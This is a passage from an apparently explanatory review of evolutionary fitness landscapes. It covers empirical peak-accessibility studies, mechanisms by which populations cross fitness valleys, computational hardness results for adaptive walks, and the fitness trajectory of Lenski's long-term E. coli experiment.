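The DHFR result looks less typical compared with landscapes of the short DNA sites where regulator proteins bind to switch genes on or off. In these experiments, researchers placed variants of a binding site next to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The more strongly the regulator binds to the site, the less the cell glows. The researchers sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced each group to identify its variants.

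One of these is the TetR landscape, which covers a binding site that helps control a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Only 58 of its 2,092 peaks gave stronger control than the natural site. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports that 20% of walks ended on one of these 58 high peaks. About 73% of starting genotypes reached a high peak at least once in 1,000 simulated walks, so high peaks were reachable from most starting points even though most walks ended elsewhere.

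*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) applied the method to CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that can each control hundreds of genes. Only 10%, 15% and 13% of walks, respectively, reached a peak stronger than the natural site. For roughly three-quarters of the starting genotypes, none of the 1,000 walks reached one.

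| Landscape | Definition of a high peak | Share of peaks that are high | Walks that end on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, 135,178 genotypes | Key amino acid at one position | 14% | 76.5% |
| DHFR, complete | Highest 14% | 14% | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein | Highest 14% | 14% | 32.4% |
| Random landscapes | Highest 14% | 14% | About 25% |
| TetR site | Stronger than natural site | 2.8% | 20% |
| CRP site | Stronger than natural site | 2.8% | 10% |
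| Fis site | Stronger than natural site | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF site | Stronger than natural site | 8.1% | 13% |

The binding-site studies used a stricter standard than the highest 14% of peaks, so their lower percentages don't by themselves mean that the landscapes are harder to climb. It is fairer to compare each landscape with shuffled versions of its own data. The CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes have almost exactly as many peaks as their shuffled versions, yet walks on the real landscapes reached high peaks almost three times as often. The position of the peaks therefore matters as well as their number. Shuffling destroys the tendency of similar sequences to bind with similar strength. That tendency can guide a walk towards the strong sites even when small peaks are almost everywhere.

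But if selection favoured the strongest possible binding, between 85% and 90% of simulated populations would still end up with a CRP, Fis or IHF site that binds no more strongly than one already found in nature.

### Reaching a high peak or the highest one

These percentages are the chance of reaching any high peak, not the global optimum specifically. In the DHFR landscape, the successful walks end on 74 different peaks, so each peak receives about 1% of all walks on average. The highest peak may well receive more than that, but most successful walks probably end on other peaks. Walks from the same starting genotype also diverge. In the CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes, when any of a genotype's 1,000 walks reached a high peak, those walks typically reached between four and six different high peaks in total.

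How much a population loses by stopping at a high peak instead of the best one depends on how close the two are in strength. Westmann and colleagues put binding sites on a scale where the strongest variant they measured scores 1. The natural Fis site scores 0.97 and the natural IHF site 0.95. Any high peak in these two landscapes is therefore at most 5% below the best measured strength, so it hardly matters which one a population reaches. The natural CRP site scores only 0.71, so a high peak in that landscape can still be well short of the best.

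A peak's rank among the other peaks doesn't show how close its fitness is to that of the best one. The highest 14% of peaks might all be nearly as good as the best, or they might include many poor ones, as they do in the complete DHFR landscape. Li and Zhang accept that a standard suited to each landscape could be more realistic, but it would make landscapes harder to compare.

### Measurement error and missing genotypes

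Random errors tend to make a landscape look more rugged than it is. If two neighbouring genotypes differ in fitness by 1% and each measurement has a typical random error of 2%, the experiment will rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Such errors can hide real peaks or create false ones, but false peaks usually outnumber hidden ones because most genotypes aren't peaks. Li and Zhang therefore expect the true chance of reaching a high peak to be somewhat higher than estimated, though most of the landscapes they used lacked the information needed to correct for error.

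The TetR study did have repeated measurements. When its simulations treated two sites as equal if they differed by no more than the experimental noise, the share of walks that reached a high peak rose from 20% to between 25% and 37%, depending on the assumed noise level. Most walks still ended on lower peaks.

Missing genotypes can create false peaks too, because a variant looks like a peak if nobody measured its fitter neighbours. In a complete landscape of eight bases, each genotype has 24 neighbours, and 4% of genotypes would be peaks if fitness values were random. After quality checks, the TetR data cover 27% of the possible genotypes, and each measured genotype has about eight measured neighbours on average. Shuffling the values among these genotypes makes about 15% of them peaks. The CRP, Fis and IHF data lack between a third and a half of the genotypes.

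Li and Zhang tested the effect of gaps by deleting genotypes from model landscapes. Deleting a random quarter of them usually lowered the success rate only slightly. The gaps in the binding-site data are much larger, so the true success rates may be noticeably higher than 10% to 20%.

### From nine bases to a whole genome

The experiments also hold the rest of the genome fixed. Researchers chose the DHFR positions because they often mutate when bacteria evolve resistance, and the binding-site positions because they matter most for binding. Westmann and colleagues suspect that mutations at less important positions would make strong binding sites easier to evolve, since they could provide smaller improvements and ways around fitness valleys.

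It is impossible to measure every variant of even one protein. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, note that a protein of N amino acids has 20^N variants, which is about 10^390 for a protein of 300. Such a protein has 5,700 variants with one change, about 16 million with two, and about 30 billion with three. Kell and Roberts argue that between 100,000 and a million well-chosen measurements may be enough for a statistical model to give a reasonable first estimate of the rest.

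A model fitted to laboratory evolution data can fail far from the sequences it was fitted to. D'Costa, Hinds and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments*, put the gene for mouse DHFR through 15 rounds of mutation and selection and fitted a model of the whole protein, 186 amino acids long, to the surviving sequences. They then simulated walks from 1,600 random sequences, and every walk ended on the same peak. This is weak evidence that the real landscape has only one peak, because the predicted peak lies far outside the region the data covered. It differs from the natural enzyme by 79 amino acids, while the surviving sequences differed from it by about 12 on average. When the team made some of the enzymes on the model's route to the peak, the starting enzyme and a version with two more mutations worked, but all the later ones were inactive.

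Laboratory conditions also limit these conclusions. Most of the landscapes in this section record binding or brightness and assume that more is better. The natural TetR binding site is not the strongest possible, perhaps because tighter binding would slow the cell's response to tetracycline. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, add that peaks and uphill routes shift with conditions such as temperature or drug concentration, so a map made in one environment may not hold in another.

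Adding more sites could raise or lower the success rate. A sequence that is a peak when only nine bases can vary may no longer be one when a tenth can, because changing the tenth may increase fitness, as changing the third gene did in the earlier two-gene example. Li and Zhang cite simulations in which peaks that were unreachable with few sites often became reachable with very many. But extra sites can also interact and create new peaks. Li and Zhang therefore leave open whether their percentages apply to real genomes, which have orders of magnitude more variable sites than any landscape they tested.

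## How populations get past fitness valleys

The simulated walks in the previous section allowed only beneficial mutations. Real populations also pick up neutral and harmful mutations, mix their genes through sex, duplicate genes and live in changing environments. Each of these can move a population from one peak to a higher one, but only under certain conditions.

### Drift along neutral networks

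Many mutations change an organism's DNA without changing its phenotype, the traits that selection acts on. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through this network without losing fitness, and different mutations become available as it moves. An apparent fitness peak may therefore be part of a plateau with a path to higher fitness elsewhere.

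The biologist Andreas Wagner found such networks in models of bacterial metabolism. *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, an Overcoming Bias post by the economist Robin Hanson, summarises this work. Wagner treats the set of chemical reactions a bacterium can carry out as its genotype, and the set of carbon sources it can live on as its phenotype. There are far more possible sets of reactions than sets of carbon sources, so a huge number of genotypes share each phenotype. *E. coli* has more than 900 reactions, and over 70% of them could be removed one at a time without slowing the growth of a cell living on glucose alone.

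*Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) calculates how much neutral networks reduce the number of peaks. It assigns each phenotype a random fitness. A network is then a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1), where ε is the number of other phenotypes within one mutation of it. This is the House of Cards formula applied to a whole network instead of a single genotype. A network with nine neighbouring phenotypes has a 10% chance of being a peak, and one with 99 has a 1% chance.

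The remaining peaks also tend to be high. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a peak with ε neighbouring phenotypes has an average height of (ε + 1)/(ε + 2), which is 0.91 for nine neighbours and 0.99 for 99. Larger networks usually border more phenotypes, so large plateaus of low fitness are uncommon.

Goldbach and colleagues, for example, studied all 16.8 million RNA sequences of 12 bases. Under the pairing rule of natural RNA, they sorted these sequences into only about 230 neutral networks. Local peaks covered less than 1% of the sequences on average, while the fittest structure covered about 3%. If each sequence had its own random fitness, 2.7% of them would be peaks. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert had reached a similar result in 2022 with computer models of RNA and proteins. According to the review by Srivastava and colleagues, the structure of these models made it easier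 to reach the fittest phenotype without any downhill step, even with random fitness values.

Networks with few neighbouring phenotypes help populations cross valleys much less. Under two of the artificial pairing rules that Goldbach and colleagues tested, the average network bordered on only 10 to 14 other structures, compared with more than 22 under most rules. Under those two rules, local peaks covered more than 3% of the sequences, and fewer populations found the best structure.

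A population can also wander on a plateau without reaching a peak. The review describes simulations with Biomorphs, a model of development that produces two-dimensional figures. On average, 68% of the simulated walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32% were still wandering after a million steps.

Hanson doubts that real organisms keep enough spare parts for these networks to exist. In one of Wagner's models, logic circuits with 16 gates evolve easily but circuits with four gates do not, even though four gates can do the same jobs. If each gate slightly reduced fitness, selection would remove the spare ones, and most of the neutral mutations would disappear with them. Wagner answers that bacteria need the extra reactions in other environments, since *E. coli* can live on more than 80 carbon sources. Hanson replies that selection would still remove anything that is useless in all of those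 environments.

Drift along a network is also slow. A neutral mutation takes over a population of N members with probability 1/N. If neutral mutations arise in a gene at a rate of u per member per generation, Nu arise in the population each generation and u eventually take over, whatever the population's size. At *E. coli*'s rate of 2.2 × 10^−10 mutations per base per generation, a neutral mutation takes over once every 18 million generations in a gene of 1,000 bases where a quarter of mutations are neutral. But a large population can explore the network without any takeover. Among 10^8 cells, five or six new neutral variants of the gene arise every generation, and each can produce further mutants while it lasts.

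The geneticist Sergey Gavrilets has argued that in spaces with very many dimensions, neutral ridges connect nearly all the high points, so populations rarely need to cross a valley. Østman and Adami dispute this in *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes*. They found that the number of peaks in the NK model kept growing exponentially as they increased the number of genes from 21 to 30, and they saw no sign of neutral ridges. This is weak evidence against Gavrilets, because the NK model draws its fitness contributions at random from a continuous range, which rules out exactly neutral mutations.

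### Drift through a valley in a small population

Wright proposed that populations get into valleys by chance. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small, partly isolated groups. A harmful mutation can take over a small group by luck and carry it into a valley. Selection then takes the group up the far side, and migrants spread the new combination of genes to the rest of the species.

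In the two-gene landscape from the first section, the single mutants are 2% less fit than ab, and AB is 5% fitter. A single mutant has an 8% chance of taking over a group of ten, almost as high as a neutral mutation's 10%. At *E. coli*'s mutation rate, such a group would still need about 7 billion generations to reach AB, mainly because so few mutations arise among ten members. But with ten million such groups evolving at the same time, the first would reach AB after about a million generations.

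In such small groups, mildly harmful mutations in all the other genes also take over almost as often as neutral ones, so the groups gradually lose fitness. A population in a valley may even die out before it reaches the other side.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli accept that drift can carry a population across a valley under some conditions, but they doubt that the new combination would then spread through the species, because when carriers of AB breed with carriers of ab, some of their offspring are Ab or aB and less fit than either parent. They also find few observations in nature that Wright's theory explains better than ordinary selection in a large population does.

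Simulations give Wright some support. Srivastava and colleagues describe work on divided populations in which uneven migration between the groups weakened selection. The weaker selection often led these populations to reach higher peaks first.

### A second mutation before the first dies out

A population can cross a fitness valley without the first, harmful mutation ever taking over. While the carriers of that mutation are dying out, one of them may acquire the second mutation, and the descendants of this double mutant can then spread. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population goes from ab to AB without most of its members ever entering the valley. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied the process as a model of cancer, in which a cell may need two mutations before it starts to outgrow its neighbours.

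Let N be the number of cells, μ the mutation rate per site, δ the fitness cost of the single mutants, and s the advantage of the double mutant. For a given order of the two mutations, the rate of successful crossings per generation is roughly

Nμ × 1/δ × μ × 2s

Each factor has a simple meaning, which we can work out for the two-gene landscape with 10^8 cells and μ = 2.2 × 10^−10:

1. The first mutation arises in Nμ = 0.022 cells per generation, or about once every 45 generations.
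2. Its lineage starts with one cell and shrinks by an average of 2% per generation. Over all generations, it contains 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/0.02 = 50 cells on average.
3. Each of these cells acquires the second mutation with probability 2.2 × 10^−10.
4. The double mutant survives its early generations and takes over with probability of about 2s, or 10%.

The product is 2.4 × 10^−11 per generation. Either mutation can come first, which doubles the rate, so the average wait is about 2 × 10^10 generations. At one generation an hour, that is more than two million years. This assumes that any base change works at each of the two sites. If only one of the three possible base changes works at each site, the wait is nine times as long.

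The depth of the valley matters less here than when a harmful mutation has to take over. If the single mutants were 20% less fit instead of 2%, their lineages would average five cells instead of 50, and the wait would be ten times as long. In a population of 1,000, the same change would lower a single mutant's chance of taking over from about 2 in 10^19 to less than 1 in 10^170.

If the single mutants were exactly as fit as ab, the valley would be a plateau and the formula above would no longer apply. Most neutral lineages also die out early, but a few grow large by luck. The chance that a neutral lineage produces a successful double mutant is about √(2μ × 2s), or 6.6 × 10^−6. The wait then falls to about 3.4 million generations.

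The table gives the average time populations of different sizes take to reach AB, with the original 2% fitness reduction and equal mutation rates in both directions.

| Population size | Usual route across | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single mutant takes over | 7 × 10^9 |
| 100 | Single mutant takes over | 4 × 10^10 |
| 1,000 | Tunnelling | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1 million | Tunnelling | 2 × 10^12 |
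| 100 million | Tunnelling | 2 × 10^10 |

A population of 1,000 is too large for genetic drift to help much and too small to produce many double mutants. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* gives a formula for the population size at which tunnelling becomes the more common route, which is about 440 with these numbers. *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) showed that wider valleys, which take more than two mutations to cross, also have such a threshold.

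### One given pair or any useful pair

The wait of 20 billion generations is for one particular pair of mutations. A population can benefit from any pair that works, so a large population has a better chance of crossing a valley than that wait suggests. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, which form about 10^13 pairs.

If one pair in a billion behaved like A and B, there would be about 10,000 useful pairs, and the first successful crossing would take about two million generations. If one pair in a million did, the first crossing would take about 2,000 generations. Nobody has measured the actual share of such pairs for a whole genome, but the calculation shows that a population can regularly find improvements of this kind even if it will almost certainly never find a particular one.

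The same reasoning applies to wider valleys, which take three mutations to cross. If every intermediate has a 2% fitness disadvantage, a population takes about 6 × 10^17 generations to acquire a given set of three mutations, but the genome has about 1.6 × 10^19 such sets. If useful triples were as common among all triples as useful pairs are among all pairs, populations would cross three-mutation valleys about 5% as often as two-mutation valleys.

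Useful pairs of mutations are probably not spread evenly. In *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, Wagner (2023) looked for mutations that improve the effects of later ones. He used the measured growth rates of *E. coli* cells with 7,882 variants of an antitoxin, a protein that protects the cell from its own toxin. Only 0.39% of the mutations both raised fitness and improved the average effect of the next mutation by more than their own benefit. After one of these mutations, 36.3% of the possible next mutations were beneficial, compared with 20.6% before it. Some harmful mutations improved the effects of later ones in much the same way, so a few harmful mutations may make many useful pairs possible.

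The supply of useful pairs of mutations also shrinks as a population improves. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations by Guo and colleagues in which populations tunnelled from one local peak to another on a landscape with many genes. These hops became rarer as fitness rose, and fitness grew only with the logarithm of time. On such a curve, if a population gains 1% between generations 1,000 and 10,000, it won't gain the next 1% until generation 100,000.

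### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Østman and Adami tested whether populations would evolve through a harmful mutation when a neutral route was also available. They simulated a population of 100 whose members all began with the same genotype and a fitness of 1. Two routes led to a fitter genotype. The short route took two mutations, but the intermediate genotype had a fitness of only 0.7. The long route went through four neutral mutations.

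Unless mutations were very rare, the populations took the short route through the valley. When single mutants are 30% less fit, a lineage of them totals about 3.3 individuals on average before it dies out, but this was often enough for one of them to acquire the second mutation.

The result depends on the mutation rate because crossing the valley takes two mutations in quick succession, whereas a population on the ridge can take its neutral steps one at a time. When mutations are rare, halving the mutation rate halves the speed along the ridge but cuts the rate of valley crossing to a quarter. The ridge is therefore faster when the mutation rate is low enough, even though it is the longer route.

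The short route was only two mutations long, and higher peaks may often be further away, though Østman and Adami argue that they tend to be close. In NK landscapes with 20 genes and moderate interactions, high peaks clustered together, so a population that had reached one could often cross a short valley to a better one. Like the number of peaks, this clustering is a property of the model and may not hold for real genomes.

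Populations have also crossed fitness valleys outside simulations. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) cites cancers, microbes and pandemic waves as settings where double mutants have arisen from less fit single mutants.

### Why a larger population does not always reach a higher peak

A large population produces more mutations and selects among them more reliably, so it usually climbs faster. But the most beneficial mutation available also tends to spread, even if it leads to a low peak. A smaller population may miss that mutation, and a less beneficial one may spread instead, from which the population can then reach a higher peak.

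In *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, Handel and Rozen (2009) simulated bacteria in flasks that started with 100, 10,000 or a million cells. Each genotype had 50 possible mutations, and every new mutation completely reshuffled the effects of later ones. They ran 100 simulations for each population size on each of 50 fitness landscapes.

The medium populations ended fitter than the large ones in an average of 21.8% of runs, with a range of 2% to 54% depending on the landscape. The small populations beat the large ones in only 0.3% of runs, but they had not finished climbing, since an average of 29 of their 50 possible mutations were still beneficial at the end. The medium populations' advantage disappeared when each mutation changed only a tenth of the later effects.

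In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, Servajean and Bitbol (2023) studied populations in which mutations were too rare for tunnelling. The first peak a population reached was often highest for an intermediate population size. Over a very long time, larger populations had higher average fitness because they spent more time on the highest peaks. These results are compatible because a large population stays longer on whichever peak it reaches, which is an advantage on the best peak and a disadvantage on a poor one.

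Evolution can become less predictable again in very large populations. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations on a measured fitness landscape of eight genes in the mould *Aspergillus niger*. Larger populations at first followed the steepest route more closely, but still larger ones produced enough double mutants to cross valleys and leave this route.

The best population size also depends on the shape of the valley. A virus that passes from host to host goes through a series of small populations, because only a few virus particles start each infection. *Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys* reports that long chains of such infections helped simulated pathogens cross long, deep valleys. High transmission worked better for short valleys because it kept the pathogen population large and produced more mutations.

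### Recombination

Sexual reproduction could speed up a crossing by combining Ab from one parent with aB from the other, but it can also break up AB once it exists. The recombination rate r is the share of offspring that inherit the two genes from different parents. It is close to zero for genes next to each other on a chromosome and 50% for genes on different chromosomes.

When AB is rare, nearly all of its mates carry ab. Recombination then separates A from B in a share r of the offspring that would otherwise have carried AB, so AB grows by about s − r per generation instead of by its full fitness advantage, s. With s = 5%, AB spreads if r is 1% but becomes rarer if r is 10%, even though it is the fittest genotype in the population.

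Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that recombination helps a population cross a valley until its rate, r, reaches about s, the advantage of the double mutant AB. Above that, it hinders crossing. Recombination at the best rate, which is low, can shorten the wait by several orders of magnitude. If recombination is frequent and the single mutants are substantially less fit, the wait in a large population grows exponentially with population size, so in practice the population never acquires the adaptation. AB would have to become common by luck before its carriers mated with each other often enough to preserve it, which is extremely unlikely in a large population.

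In the two-gene landscape, recombination would speed up the crossing by only about 1%, even at the best rate of about 0.5%. In a population of 10^8, the 2% fitness disadvantage keeps the numbers of Ab and aB carriers at about one each on average, so the two almost never meet. Recombination provides the large benefits that Weissman, Feldman and Fisher describe only when single mutants are nearly neutral and therefore more common.

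Recombination can also help when genes form modules, with strong interactions inside each module and weak ones between them. If the genes of each module lie close together on the chromosome, recombination can combine good modules from different individuals without breaking them up. Srivastava and colleagues cite theoretical work in which this strongly sped up adaptation on rugged landscapes. Theory predicts that without this arrangement, recombining populations are more likely than asexual ones to get stuck on local peaks.

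### Gene duplication

Cells sometimes copy a stretch of DNA twice, which leaves them with a spare copy of a gene. One copy can keep doing the original job while the other accumulates mutations that would otherwise be harmful. Duplication can therefore let a population cross what would have been a fitness valley without losing fitness.

Suppose that A and B are changes at two sites in a gene that has a spare copy, and that the working copy fully compensates when the spare has only one of the changes. Ab and aB are then neutral. In a population of 10^8 cells, the wait for a successful double mutant falls from about 20 billion generations to the 3.4 million calculated above for a plateau. This assumes that every cell has the spare copy and that AB gives its full benefit even though the old version of the gene is still present.

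The spare copy also has to survive that long. Cells can delete it, and selection favours the cells that do if the copy wastes energy or produces too much protein. Even if the copy does no harm, a mutation is more likely to disable it than to give it a useful new function. If a third of the mutations in a 1,000-base gene disable it, a broken version of the spare copy would take over by drift after about 14 million generations on average. In this example, a given pair has a reasonable chance of arriving in time, but only if deletions are rare.

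Most theory assumes a genome of fixed length, so it is hard to estimate how often duplication provides a way off a peak. Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers studying fitness landscapes have given little attention to changes in genome size. In one of the few studies they cite, inserting or deleting bases in model RNA molecules was about as likely to produce a new structure as changing a base. Changes in length put more neighbouring genotypes within a population's reach, besides any spare copies they create.

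### Environments that change the landscape

Fisher thought that populations could leave a peak without luck. According to Østman and Adami, he expected landscapes to change so often that a population could stay on its peak until new beneficial mutations became possible.

Suppose a long drought makes Ab 3% fitter than ab. In a population of 10^8 cells, a successful A mutation would arise after about 800 generations on average and take about 1,100 more to spread. When the rain returns, Ab is again less fit than ab, but the whole population is now Ab. From there, as in the first section, it evolves to AB about 77% of the time and otherwise returns to ab. The drought lets the population cross the valley in a few thousand generations instead of 20 billion.

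If the population falls back to ab, it has another chance to reach AB in the next drought. The probability of reaching AB within three droughts would be about 99%, as long as each drought lasts long enough and AB remains the fittest genotype throughout. A drought of 100 generations would usually end before a successful A mutation appeared.

Most environmental changes will not favour the mutation that leads to a higher peak. A change can also lower that peak and drive a population off it, so frequent changes may prevent a population from staying on a good design. Environmental change most clearly benefits populations that are otherwise likely to stall. In simulations that Srivastava and colleagues describe, a changing landscape helped populations with recombination escape from local peaks, and recombination then became an advantage in the long run.

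Other species are part of the environment too, and their evolution can change which genotypes are fit. The same review describes simulations of small landscapes in which these interactions made it harder overall for a species to reach its own highest peak.

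## When time and chance limit evolution more than traps do

The routes across fitness valleys in the previous section all start with a population that has already climbed to a local peak. Biologists have usually assumed that this climb is quick. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Artem Kaznatcheev argued that on some landscapes the uphill route is so long that a population never reaches any peak, even with no valley in its way.

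### Easy and hard landscapes

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A landscape is easy if the number of steps to a local peak grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of genes, n, and hard if it grows faster than any power. With 100 genes, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2^n is about 10^30. Strictly, the definition applies to a family of landscapes with more and more genes, and the same family can be easy for one kind of search and hard for another.

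If each gene has a version that is better whatever the other genes are, no gene has to change more than once, so every adaptive walk ends within as many steps as there are genes. Walks can become much longer when a mutation is beneficial in combination with some versions of the other genes and harmful with others, because the same gene may then change back and forth many times.

Three genes are enough to show this. Suppose that fitness rises by 0.01 at each step along the following sequence, from 1.00 to 1.07:

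abc → abC → aBC → aBc → ABc → ABC → AbC → Abc

This is an accessible path of seven steps through all eight genotypes. The third gene changes four times, the second twice and the first once. Abc is the only peak, and the landscape has no reciprocal sign epistasis.

A fourth gene lengthens the path from 7 steps to 15. With version d of this gene, the eight genotypes keep their old fitness order. With version D, all of them are fitter than any genotype with d, but their order is reversed. A population can climb the first seven steps, gain D, and then climb back through the same genotypes in the opposite direction. Each further gene doubles the length and adds one, so n genes give 2^n − 1 steps. That is about a million steps for 20 genes and 10^30 for 100. Mathematicians call this construction the Klee–Minty cube.

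But a population would rarely take the long route. In the three-gene example, the mutation from a to A leads straight from abc to the peak and is the most beneficial one available. Even if every beneficial mutation is equally likely to take over, the walk takes only about three steps on average and follows the full route once in 24 attempts. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a landscape on which 101 genes allow an uphill route of about 336 million steps. The route's first and last genotypes differ by one mutation, so a population could get from one to the other in a single step. A landscape is hard for evolution only if the routes that populations are likely to take are long.

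### Which results are proved

The table lists the main mathematical results. All but the last are proved without further assumptions.

| Landscapes with n genes | Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each gene has one best version | Every uphill walk takes at most n steps | None |
| Genes interact in pairs that form a tree | Every uphill walk takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps | None |
| Some landscapes with a single peak | A random uphill walk is usually too long | None |
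| Some NK landscapes with K = 2 | Every uphill walk from certain genotypes is exponentially long | None |
| All NK landscapes with K = 2 | No process finds a local peak quickly on every one | Some problems in the class PLS have no fast solution |

In an NK landscape with K = 2, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two other genes. Kaznatcheev showed that every uphill walk in such a landscape can be exponentially long, starting from a puzzle called weighted 2-SAT. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of weighted conditions, such as "x is yes or y is no", and the score is the total weight of the conditions that hold. Computer scientists had already proved that for some lists and starting points, every sequence of changes that each raise the score is exponentially long.

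Kaznatcheev translated the puzzle into a landscape with one gene for each variable and one for each condition. Once every condition gene is in its best version, a mutation in a variable gene raises fitness exactly when the matching change raises the score, so the long sequences become long uphill walks. From some genotypes, every walk takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a positive constant.

This result covers only searches that move to a fitter single mutant at each step, but real populations also have sex, drift and double mutations. The result in the last row of the table covers these too, but it depends on the assumption that some problems in PLS cannot be solved quickly. PLS is the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check whether any small change improves a solution. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. Even if it is true, a process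 could still find a peak quickly on most NK landscapes, because that result implies only that the process must fail to do so on some.

The result for landscapes with a single peak is the most surprising. These landscapes have no reciprocal sign epistasis, and every genotype has a route to the peak of at most n steps, where n is the number of genes. But on some of them, a random uphill walk almost always takes at least e^(cn^(1/3)) steps. The theorem holds for large enough n and doesn't specify the constant c. If c were 1, the minimum would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and about 10^43 for a million. A family of landscapes can therefore be hard in the mathematical sense even if its smaller members are quick to climb.

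### Whether natural landscapes are hard

Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to nature, because nobody knows whether hard landscapes exist there or how common they are. They also consider the models gross oversimplifications of evolution. One example they quote from Kaznatcheev's later work is a landscape of 120 genes, designed to be difficult, where a population that gained a new mutation every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. On the completely random landscapes discussed earlier, however, a walk with 100 DNA sites ends after about six steps.

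Kaznatcheev studies worst cases because biologists have no good evidence for the probability distributions they use to define a typical landscape. This is a fair objection to assuming that peaks are easy to reach, but it isn't evidence that peaks in natural landscapes are hard to reach.

Later work has tried to identify which gene interactions make a landscape hard. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if the interactions form a tree, a network without loops, a population always reaches a peak in few steps, at most 5,050 for 100 genes. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, describe a broader class in which the genes have an order and each gene's best version depends only on the genes before it. Once the earlier genes have settled, the next one has a fixed best version, so random uphill walks finish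 quickly. A walk that always takes the steepest step can still need exponentially many steps on some of these landscapes.

A fitness landscape can be hard even when most pairs of genes don't interact. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built a hard landscape from a chain of eight-gene groups, with links only between neighbouring groups. From one starting genotype, every uphill walk is exponentially long, although an algorithm given the full description of the landscape would find the best genotype quickly. This weakens the objection that a landscape could be hard only if its genes interacted implausibly densely. However, some of the fitness effects have to roughly double from each group to the next, and no biologist has found such a chain in an organism.

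The antibody genes of immune cells look like a counterexample in nature. They adapt to an infection within days and typically stop after six to eight DNA changes. Kaznatcheev replies that researchers did not test all the neighbouring mutants, so the genes may not have reached a peak. Evolution may also have shaped this system to adapt unusually fast, since enzymes raise the mutation rate of antibody genes about a millionfold. He thinks bacteria that evolve for many years in a constant environment are a better test.

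### Sixty thousand generations in a constant environment

The biologist Richard Lenski began such an experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose. The team freezes samples every 500 generations. To measure fitness, they can later revive a sample, grow it together with the ancestor or another reference strain, and take the ratio of the two growth rates.

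Fitness rose in large steps during the first 2,000 generations and then more slowly. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for its average value w after t generations. The fitted versions appear in Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*:

- Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

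The first curve levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The power law has no ceiling, but each further 24% gain takes about ten times as long as the one before it. Both fit the first 50,000 generations well, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.981, according to slides from a 2017 talk by Lenski. They differed more clearly when the team fitted them to only the first 20,000 generations. The power law then predicted the later data accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

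Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000.

| Generations | Gain predicted by ceiling curve | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

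Average fitness increased in all nine populations during both periods. The gain was somewhat larger than even the power law predicted, though the difference was only marginally significant.

In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the 2013 data and found the same long-term rise in fitness whether they calculated it per generation or per daily growth cycle. But the two measures ranked the 12 populations differently at almost every time point, so comparisons between populations are less certain than the overall rise.

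### What continued improvement says about peaks

Lenski's populations kept improving for 60,000 generations, so they probably hadn't settled on a local peak. They may have paused at low peaks and then crossed small valleys to higher ones, which Kaznatcheev admits is hard to rule out.

The results also don't show that the landscape is hard. Kaznatcheev cites an estimate that as few as 100 beneficial point mutations took over a population in the first 20,000 generations, or one every 200 generations. If 1% of the 4.6 million bases in the genome could be improved independently, the landscape would be as easy as possible, but at that rate the population would need about nine million generations to reach the peak, or almost 4,000 years at 6.6 generations a day. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that the slowing rise in fitness does little to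 distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations don't interact.

The data also don't show that fitness can rise forever. They are evidence against one curve with a ceiling of 1.70, but a curve with a higher ceiling might fit. The power law predicts a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations. Testing that prediction would take more than 400 years.

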